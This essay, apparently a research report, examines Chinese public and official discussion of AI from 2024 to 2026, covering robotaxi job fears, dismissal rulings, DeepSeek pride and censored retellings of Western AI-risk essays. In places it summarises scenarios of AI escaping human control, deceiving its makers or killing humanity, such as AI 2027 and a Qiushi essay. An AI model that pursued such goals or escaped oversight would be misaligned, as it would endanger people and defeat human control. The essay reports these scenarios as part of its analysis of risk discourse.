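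The lack of posts about the strike is weak evidence that it didn't happen, because King and colleagues' work on censorship suggests that censors would have been especially likely to delete posts about an organised protest by drivers. The foreign press provides better evidence. Reporters from Reuters and Bloomberg visited Wuhan that summer and interviewed drivers who spoke freely about their fears, yet neither report mentions a strike. A large strike is therefore unlikely, although the reporters could have missed a small or brief one.

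There is no sign that censors tried to suppress all complaints about lost jobs. The topic reached the top of search rankings, and Sun and colleagues could still collect thousands of comments about drivers. China Daily (2024) listed employment among the problems with robotaxis on 22 July, two weeks after the collision. But nobody is known to have tracked deletions as King's team did in 2011, so the number of deleted posts is unknown. The sentiment studies also leave out posts deleted before the researchers collected their data.

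### The effect on policy

Sheehan argues that the Wuhan dispute made Chinese officials take AI job losses and the public's fear of them seriously. The main evidence is that several influential people in Chinese AI policy gave Sheehan this explanation independently, at different times. When Sheehan repeated the ranking exercise in early 2026, employment had risen from sixth place to second, almost level with misinformation.

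Online anger has led to new rules before. *China on AI Job Loss*, an article by Stephen G. in the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes a September 2020 magazine investigation into the pressure that delivery apps put on their drivers. The investigation caused a public outcry, and in 2021 the government told the platforms to loosen delivery deadlines and ensure that drivers earned at least the minimum wage.

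Official texts on AI and jobs did become more direct, but only a year after the dispute:

- In August 2025 the government's "AI+" plan for spreading AI through the economy called for assessments of the risk to employment. A national standard with guidance on such assessments followed a few months later, though it is not mandatory.
- In September 2025 the second version of the national AI Safety and Governance Framework warned of "a significant decline in demand for traditional labor".
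- In January 2026 the Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security promised documents on how to promote employment in response to AI.
- In March 2026 the new Five-Year Plan included a commitment to deal with AI's impact on jobs.

The first version of the framework fits poorly with Sheehan's account. It came out in September 2024, two months after the dispute, yet it referred only mildly to AI "transforming traditional views on employment". The drafters may have finished most of it before July, but the text gives no sign that they suddenly changed their minds.

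The rankings cannot show what caused the change either. Only a dozen people took part, and Sheehan calls the exercises "very unscientific". Replacing a few participants could have changed the order. Those who named Wuhan as the turning point may also have settled on a memorable story after jobs had already become a policy concern. Sheehan admits that a short-lived argument on social media seems too small to have caused such a large shift, and finds the rumour of a strike plausible partly for that reason.

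A weak labour market also contributed throughout the period, with youth unemployment at a record 21.3% in mid-2023 and, under a new method of counting, 18.9% in August 2025. So did large improvements in AI's capabilities and, after the DeepSeek surge of January 2025, much wider public attention to AI in China. Wuhan probably gave officials an early and vivid example of a problem that these pressures would have forced them to face anyway.

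The outcry did not slow the rollout of robotaxis. Within weeks, the southern island of Hengqin allowed tests of autonomous vehicles on all its public roads, and Guangzhou announced that it would open roads across the city. The authorities stopped issuing new licences in 2026 in response to a breakdown in Wuhan, where more than 100 Apollo Go cars stalled and stranded passengers, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026).

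### From taxi drivers to office workers

In 2025 the discussion moved beyond drivers. At the annual session of China's legislature that spring, Liu Qingfeng, head of the AI company iFlytek, proposed special insurance for people who lose their jobs to AI and a grace period of six to 12 months before layoffs. Lü Guoquan, a senior official in the national trade union federation, pointed to foreign measures that China could copy, including limits on what share of the workers in one position a company may replace. In November a DeepSeek representative told a conference in Wuzhen that AI would eventually replace most human jobs and that AI companies should warn the public which jobs would go first.

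The clearest official response came on 26 December 2025, when Beijing's human resources bureau published an arbitration case about a worker surnamed Liu. According to L&E Global (2026), an alliance of employment law firms, Liu had collected map data by hand for a technology company since 2009. In early 2024 the company switched to AI-led automated collection and closed Liu's department, and it dismissed Liu that December.

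Chinese law allows an employer to end a contract if a "major change in objective circumstances" makes it impossible to carry out and the two sides cannot agree on new terms. The company argued that AI was such a change. According to Huanqiu's *员工因岗位被AI替代遭解雇 北京仲裁案例明确*, the arbitrators disagreed because the change has to be unforeseeable and beyond the employer's control, like a natural disaster or a new law that forces a factory to move. The company had chosen to adopt AI in order to compete, so it could not pass the risk on to Liu. The arbitrators ordered the company to pay 791,815 yuan, about $114,000.

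State media praised the decision for giving workers peace of mind. According to Stephen G., many Zhihu users saw another company trying to avoid severance pay. They argued that the ruling would not deter others, because few workers go through arbitration, partly for fear that a record of it will put off future employers, and because a company that loses may only have to pay what it already owed. Stephen G. does not count these comments, so it is unclear how common the doubts were, but they show that people could still publicly question how well the law protects workers, even after the authorities' 2025 campaign against pessimistic content.

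The Zhihu users had a point about the ruling's limits. It stops employers from using AI as a legal excuse for dismissal, but they can still let short-term contracts expire or leave posts empty when people quit. It also probably wouldn't help the drivers in Wuhan, since a self-employed driver who loses passengers to a robotaxi has no employer to take to arbitration.

Courts have since ruled the same way. In April 2026 a Hangzhou court published its decision that a technology company had unlawfully dismissed a worker named Zhou after replacing the role with AI. OPB's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026) reports that legal scholars welcomed the decision as a reassuring sign for labour rights while China's leadership is pressing industries to adopt AI widely.

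By August 2026, coders, translators and scriptwriters were describing layoffs and falling pay (Chan and Fu, 2026, *His boss asked if AI could replace human coders*). An analyst in Beijing told Chan and Fu that there was still "far less anti-AI sentiment" in China than elsewhere, and that people worried about being replaced were often keen to try their own AI businesses. Fei Zhaojun, a programmer who lost his job along with about 160 colleagues, thought people had to use AI now because everyone else did, even if it turned out to be a disaster that replaced all humans.

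## 2025: DeepSeek pride and the retelling of Western warnings

### The DeepSeek surge

Most people in China had not heard of DeepSeek before late January 2025. Liang Wenfeng, co-founder of the AI-driven hedge fund High-Flyer, started the company in 2023. Around noon on 20 January, it released R1, a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. Geopolitechs, a site that covers Chinese technology policy, reports that Liang then went straight to the leadership's compound in Beijing for Premier Li Qiang's symposium on the government work report. He was the only guest from a company that makes large language models. The state broadcaster CCTV published footage of Liang there. Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation* describes the people around him as grey-haired academics and officials.

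DeepSeek dominated Weibo the following weekend, as its app climbed the American download charts. Dao Insights' *What do Chinese netizens say about DeepSeek, the “ChatGPT killer” AI?* gives figures for three hashtags on the hot search list: "DeepSeek" was first with 110 million views, Liang's trip home for the Lunar New Year was fourth with 41.87 million, and the team's many recent graduates were ninth with 29.11 million. On Monday 27 January, American and European technology stocks lost nearly $1 trillion in value, and the mood on Weibo became triumphant. McCarthy's *China celebrates DeepSeek’s breakout AI success as tech race heats up* reports that more than a dozen related hashtags were trending early that week, including "DeepSeek overturns the US stocks overnight", which had tens of millions of views.

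The 110 million views amount to fewer than one for every five monthly users of Weibo. In early 2023, the hashtag about professions that ChatGPT could replace had over 120 million views. Journalists recorded both counts while the topics were still active, so the final totals may differ. The counts are no evidence that pride in DeepSeek reached a larger audience than the fear of losing work to ChatGPT.

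The best-known post came from Feng Ji, producer of the hit video game *Black Myth: Wukong*, who wrote on Weibo that DeepSeek might "change a nation’s fortune". Bloomberg's *Chinese Cheer DeepSeek as Tech Victory in Face of US Curbs* also quotes a user who thought the fall in share prices proved that American limits on chip exports had "failed completely". *DeepSeek*, an article on the University of Technology Sydney's website, quotes a popular comment that called the model "the best new year gift". The South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng gets hero’s welcome* (2025) reports that people in Liang's home village put up a red banner reading "hometown pride".

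State media helped make DeepSeek's founder, Liang, a hero. CCTV showed him beside the premier a week before the markets fell, and state-linked outlets then interviewed early associates who remembered a "nerdy" man with a terrible haircut. Hu Xijin, a former editor of Global Times, posted that DeepSeek had shaken "the myth of America’s invincibility in high tech". But nobody has documented which accounts started the hashtags, and a story about a small Chinese company frightening Wall Street needed little official help to spread.

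None of the hashtags on record concerned AI safety. English-language reports list fewer than half of those that trended, so a minor one about safety could be missing, but it would still have been a small part of the discussion. Skeptical users thought the model's key ingredients still came from Silicon Valley, or suspected that High-Flyer had something to do with a sudden rise in related Chinese shares just before the holiday. R1 was many people's first experience of an advanced chatbot, since American ones were hard to use in China, and some users were already describing it as a therapist or a close friend.

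Experts raised more serious doubts a few months later. Hundreds of Chinese hospitals had adopted DeepSeek by late April, when medical researchers linked to Tsinghua University asked in the American journal *JAMA* whether this was "too fast, too soon". They wrote that "social media discourse" was pressuring hospitals to use the model to avoid seeming backward, and that some patients insisted on treatments it had recommended. Other Tsinghua scientists found that the training method behind reasoning models such as R1 did not enable these models to solve problems that their underlying models could not. Weibo users made fun of chatbots' mistakes. All of these critics thought people were trusting AI too much, but they objected that it was less capable than advertised, whereas people who fear extinction worry that it will become too capable.

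### Nine Chinese versions of *AI 2027*

Chinese readers encountered that fear in April through *AI 2027*, a scenario by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors. In it, an American company called OpenBrain races a Chinese one called DeepCent to build superhuman AI. Chinese spies steal an American model, and companies on both sides neglect safety to stay ahead. In one ending, AI kills humanity with a biological weapon. In the other, a small American committee gets its AI under control just in time and makes a deal with a weaker Chinese system.

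Researchers who searched Chinese platforms, mostly for material from 4 to 7 April, found nine items about the scenario.

| Item | Views | Treatment of China |
|---|---|---|
| "Doomsday Timeline is Here!", on WeChat, Sina Finance and The Paper | Unknown | Absent from the timeline |
| Zhihu discussion thread | 155,480 | Discussed at length |
| Weibo post by "AI Fish PhD" | Unknown | Brief mention of the race |
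| Bilibili video walkthrough | 105 | Mostly kept, without protests against the Chinese state |
| Bilibili excerpt from a podcast with two of the authors | 844 | Ends before the section on China |
| Liu Wei's personal blog | Unknown | Discussed under a nickname for China |
| "A Science Fiction Article", on Juejin | 24 | Kept, including Taiwan and the theft of the model |
| Liu Pangpang's post on Tencent News | Unknown | Rivalry removed, apart from a joke |
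| Summary on the site Yumiok | Unknown | Absent |

The first article came from AI Era, a WeChat account with millions of followers. Its timeline runs from the world's most expensive AI in late 2025 to December 2027, when humans have "only a few months left" to control their future. The article removes every mention of China but keeps the prospect of humanity losing control, and it reports that Kokotajlo put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 70%. The Paper, a state-owned news site, published the article. King and colleagues' findings on censorship would predict this.

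On Weibo, AI Fish PhD, an account linked to Peking University, presented the scenario as a serious projection and called for a wider conversation about the kind of future people want. The account mentioned that US-China rivalry makes it hard to slow down, but did not elaborate.

Zhihu users were much less restrained. Many objected that *AI 2027* made China the villain, and one asked why former OpenAI employees hated China when so many of the company's staff were Chinese immigrants. Some dismissed the scenario as half science fiction, written to influence American policy. Others argued about whether AI would be as hard to control as *AI 2027* predicts, and one user took the forecast more seriously because Kokotajlo's earlier predictions had come true. The thread had by far the most views of any item with a known count, so the subject of China was easy to find. But defending China against an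 American story carries little risk, and nobody in the thread is reported to have discussed the scenario's coup against the Communist Party.

The nine items do not represent nine independent decisions about what to leave out. Several writers called the 71-page scenario a "76-page document", which suggests that they copied from each other. The Yumiok summary has the wrong page count and doesn't mention China, so its author may have copied a text that already left China out. The podcast excerpt is also doubtful evidence, because it consists of the first four sections of a three-hour conversation and the uploader may simply have stopped after 46 minutes.

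### Who removed China, and why

Calvin Duff later examined a larger set of 61 Chinese sources on four Western essays about superhuman AI for *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026). The essays were *AI 2027*; *Situational Awareness*, in which Leopold Aschenbrenner calls for an American "Manhattan Project" for AI; *Superintelligence Strategy*, on how states might deter each other from building superhuman AI; and *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), on the dangers of powerful AI, by Dario Amodei, the head of the American company Anthropic.

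Most of the sources had between 1,000 and 100,000 views. Duff estimates that *AI 2027* and Amodei's essay each reached over a million readers in total. That is a large audience for long texts about losing control of AI, but a single DeepSeek hashtag got over a hundred times as many views in a few days.

Duff classed 85% of the sources as neutral, meaning that the writers took no position on the essay they described. Duff also calls the coverage "serious, sympathetic engagement", but a neutral summary shows only that an editor found the subject interesting, not that the editor or the readers agreed with the essay.

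Only 43% of the sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, although it is a central theme of all four essays. The share was 60% for *AI 2027* and 18% for Amodei's essay. Some of this difference probably comes from the texts. *AI 2027* is a story about a race between the two countries, so it is hard to retell without mentioning their rivalry. Amodei's essay is organised as a list of dangers, so the passages on China are easier to leave out. They are also more sensitive, because Amodei names the Chinese Communist Party as a threat.

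A direct state order is the least likely reason for the omissions. All four essays remained freely accessible in mainland China, and some writers discussed China openly without reported consequences. Access to the originals is fairly weak evidence by itself, because long English texts reach few Chinese readers, and the authorities could tolerate them while telling Chinese outlets to be careful. The variety among the retellings is stronger evidence, because a general instruction should have produced more uniform cuts.

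Audience interest explains some of the pattern. People who follow AI accounts on WeChat may care more about new capabilities than about diplomacy, which would also help explain why Duff found only six articles on *Superintelligence Strategy*. But audience interest cannot explain the most careful edits. The financial news site Wall Street News translated nearly all of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that singled out the Party. A headhunting firm changed "CCP" to "large state entities". Editors who publish thousands of words do not cut one paragraph because it might bore readers. Self-censorship is the best explanation here, whether the translator acted alone or followed a house rule. For short summaries that never mention China, nobody can tell self-censorship from a lack of interest or space.

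### Hinton in Shanghai

In July 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, whose 2023 departure from Google barely appears in accounts of Weibo, warned Chinese audiences about extinction in person. He was making his first visit to China, for the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The city's Party secretary, Chen Jining, received Hinton and other experts on 24 July, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025).

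China Daily's *International award winners among Shanghai audience for World AI Conference* reported that Hinton compared AI to a cute tiger cub that becomes dangerous when it grows up. It also reported his argument that countries will work together to keep AI under human control even if they compete over other uses. Hinton thought this was possible because the methods for making AI benevolent may be partly separate from those for making it smarter, so a country could share the first without revealing the second.

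Pandaily's *AI ‘Godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton Urges Global AI Cooperation at WAIC 2025* claims that Hinton's warnings "quickly went viral on Chinese social media". Chinese reporters summed them up with the idiom *yang hu wei huan* (养虎为患), to raise a tiger and suffer for it. Pandaily gives no hashtag or view count, so the warnings may have been a top trend or may have spread mainly among technology accounts. Hinton's message had hardly changed since 2023, but by 2025 he had a Nobel Prize and was speaking in Shanghai with official approval, which gave Chinese media a local angle.

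The reaction was not all favourable. Dong Ting, a researcher at Tsinghua University, described officials and scientists who "nodded gravely" at the speech and then went back to competing. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025), first published in China Daily, Dong argues that nobody can yet prove which danger from AI is greatest, so countries and companies promote the definition that suits them. In Dong's account, talk of existential risk from the most advanced models draws attention to Silicon Valley and makes its companies essential partners in controlling the danger. Dong applies the same reasoning to China, whose description of AI safety as a "global public good" challenges Western dominance. The argument explains why the warnings had not produced cooperation, but it doesn't address whether Hinton was right, since a company can profit from a true warning.

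### The CAC's campaigns

The CAC ran two campaigns in 2025 that might have discouraged people from posting about the dangers of AI. It announced the first, against the misuse of AI, on 30 April. According to the translation in SLWIP's *China Launches Special Campaign to “Clear Up and Rectify the Abuse*, the first phase dealt with illegal AI applications and the labelling of AI-generated material, and the second with people who used AI to produce rumours, false information and pornography. Jiang's (2025) *Cyberspace body handles over 3,500 violations involving AI-related products* reports that the authorities had handled more than 3,500 AI products, 960,000 pieces of content and 3,700 accounts by 20 June. The campaign targeted things people made with AI, so it did not cover a post arguing that AI is dangerous unless a moderator treated the post as a rumour.

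The second campaign, in September, was a more plausible threat to such posts because the CAC aimed it at "pessimistic and negative sentiments". Users who documented "lying flat", or doing as little work as possible, disappeared from the video platforms Douyin and Bilibili, according to Global Voices' *China’s Cyberspace Administration is suppressing ‘pessimistic and negative sentiments’ online* (2025). Zhang Xuefeng, a popular education adviser, temporarily lost access to social media. Shijie Wang explains in *Beijing’s War on ‘Negative Energy’* (2025) that the CAC was treating frustration over youth unemployment and social anxiety as a threat to national security. Weibo had particular reason to be cautious because the CAC had disciplined it that same month over celebrity trivia in its trending topics, Egypt Independent reports.

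A graduate's post saying that AI had made job hunting pointless would have come close to what the CAC was trying to remove. No source reports that censors deleted such a post, or one about extinction, under either campaign. Zhihu users could still criticise the Beijing arbitration ruling that December. The campaigns may have made some people more careful when writing about jobs, but there is no evidence that they reduced discussion of existential risk.

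### Explanations for the scarcity of alarm

In a 2025 KPMG survey of 47 countries, 69% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% in the United States. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026) offers several reasons for the difference.

One is trust in regulation. Some parents told the newspaper that they let their children use AI toys because they believed the government would not allow anything harmful. Other users had found the rules easy to evade. A feminist group pointed to openly circulating tutorials for making sexual deepfakes, and its attempts to report the images failed. This trust also depends on regulators being able to see and ban the danger, so it gives less reason for calm about a system that escapes everyone's control.

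The experience of rapid growth is another reason. The technology writer Afra Wang describes a grandmother who once walked five hours to buy a clock and now shops on a smartphone while delivery drones fly overhead. To someone with that history, AI looks like the next improvement. This explanation fits older people best, because growth has slowed and the young people whose pessimism worried the CAC have seen less of it.

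National pride was easy to see in January 2025, and again in early 2026, when a hashtag about foreigners praising Seedance 2.0, a Chinese video generator, became a top trend. Feng Ji expressed both pride and worry. He had celebrated DeepSeek as a change in the nation's fortune, but after Seedance appeared, he wrote that intellectual property law faced "unprecedented challenges".

In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (2026), the human rights researcher Yaqiu Wang attributes the quiet to "control, not consent". Censors have removed articles that urged the government to allow foreign AI tools or warned that AI would lower the quality of creative work. When Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua, criticised a planned national cyber identity system, the authorities deleted the posts and suspended Lao's account. China also has no independent unions or digital rights groups to turn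 complaints into a campaign, as such groups do in the United States.

Yaqiu Wang's explanation works better for some risks than for others. Wang's clearest evidence of punishment concerns surveillance, the top concern in the 2024 student survey, so a lack of posts about it is almost no evidence of how much people worry. Writers could, however, discuss extinction on state-owned sites. Few students in the same survey thought AI could threaten human existence, and they had less reason to hide that belief from a researcher than to hide a complaint about the police. Censorship may still have shaped their beliefs by limiting the bad news about AI that reached them. But it explains the absence of organised opposition better than it explains the small number of people who fear extinction.

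### Official warnings in 2026

Warnings about extinction became more common in Chinese media in 2026, including in state outlets. In January, People's Daily published a conversation with Yi Zeng, who had led the 2023 survey on the pause letter, titled *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence"). In September, Global Times reported a warning from three Anthropic researchers that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Cowhig (2026) translated the report in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*.

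That week the business site Huxiu republished a WeChat essay, *迎接被深度“去权”的未来* (2026), about a future in which people lose power over their own lives. Its author noted that Silicon Valley has a motive to present itself as the only safe guardian of a dangerous technology, but found it hard to keep dismissing the threat as outsiders' science fiction when the people who build the models were warning about it.

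In October The Paper interviewed Nicolas Miailhe, who runs an organisation that promotes international talks on AI safety. The interview was published as 澎湃新闻's *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (2026) ("Miailhe: If AI has a 20% chance of destroying humanity, what should we do?"). Miailhe took the figure from Hinton and other leading scientists and pointed out that aviation and medicine accept only risks far below 1%. He also called for a slower race, which would require the United States and China to agree on what neither should do. The part about rivalry, which a Chinese publisher might have been expected to cut six months earlier, suited the official line because Miailhe presented China as a necessary partner.

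The most authoritative warning appeared on 16 November in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), published under the byline Qing Yuan, lists deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons, then describes an "even more alarming" danger. Qing writes that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect and even threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

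The passage is one sentence in a long essay on global governance, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Qing calls for better testing, early warning and emergency plans to keep AI always under human control, while leaving companies room to experiment, but does not propose slowing AI down. Qing also criticises unnamed countries for export controls and exclusive clubs, and recommends that governments begin with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings and disaster relief.

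On 27 November *Qiushi* published a shorter version, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战*, on its website, evidently to bring the warning to more people. It keeps the sentence about human survival word for word but leaves out all of the proposed remedies.
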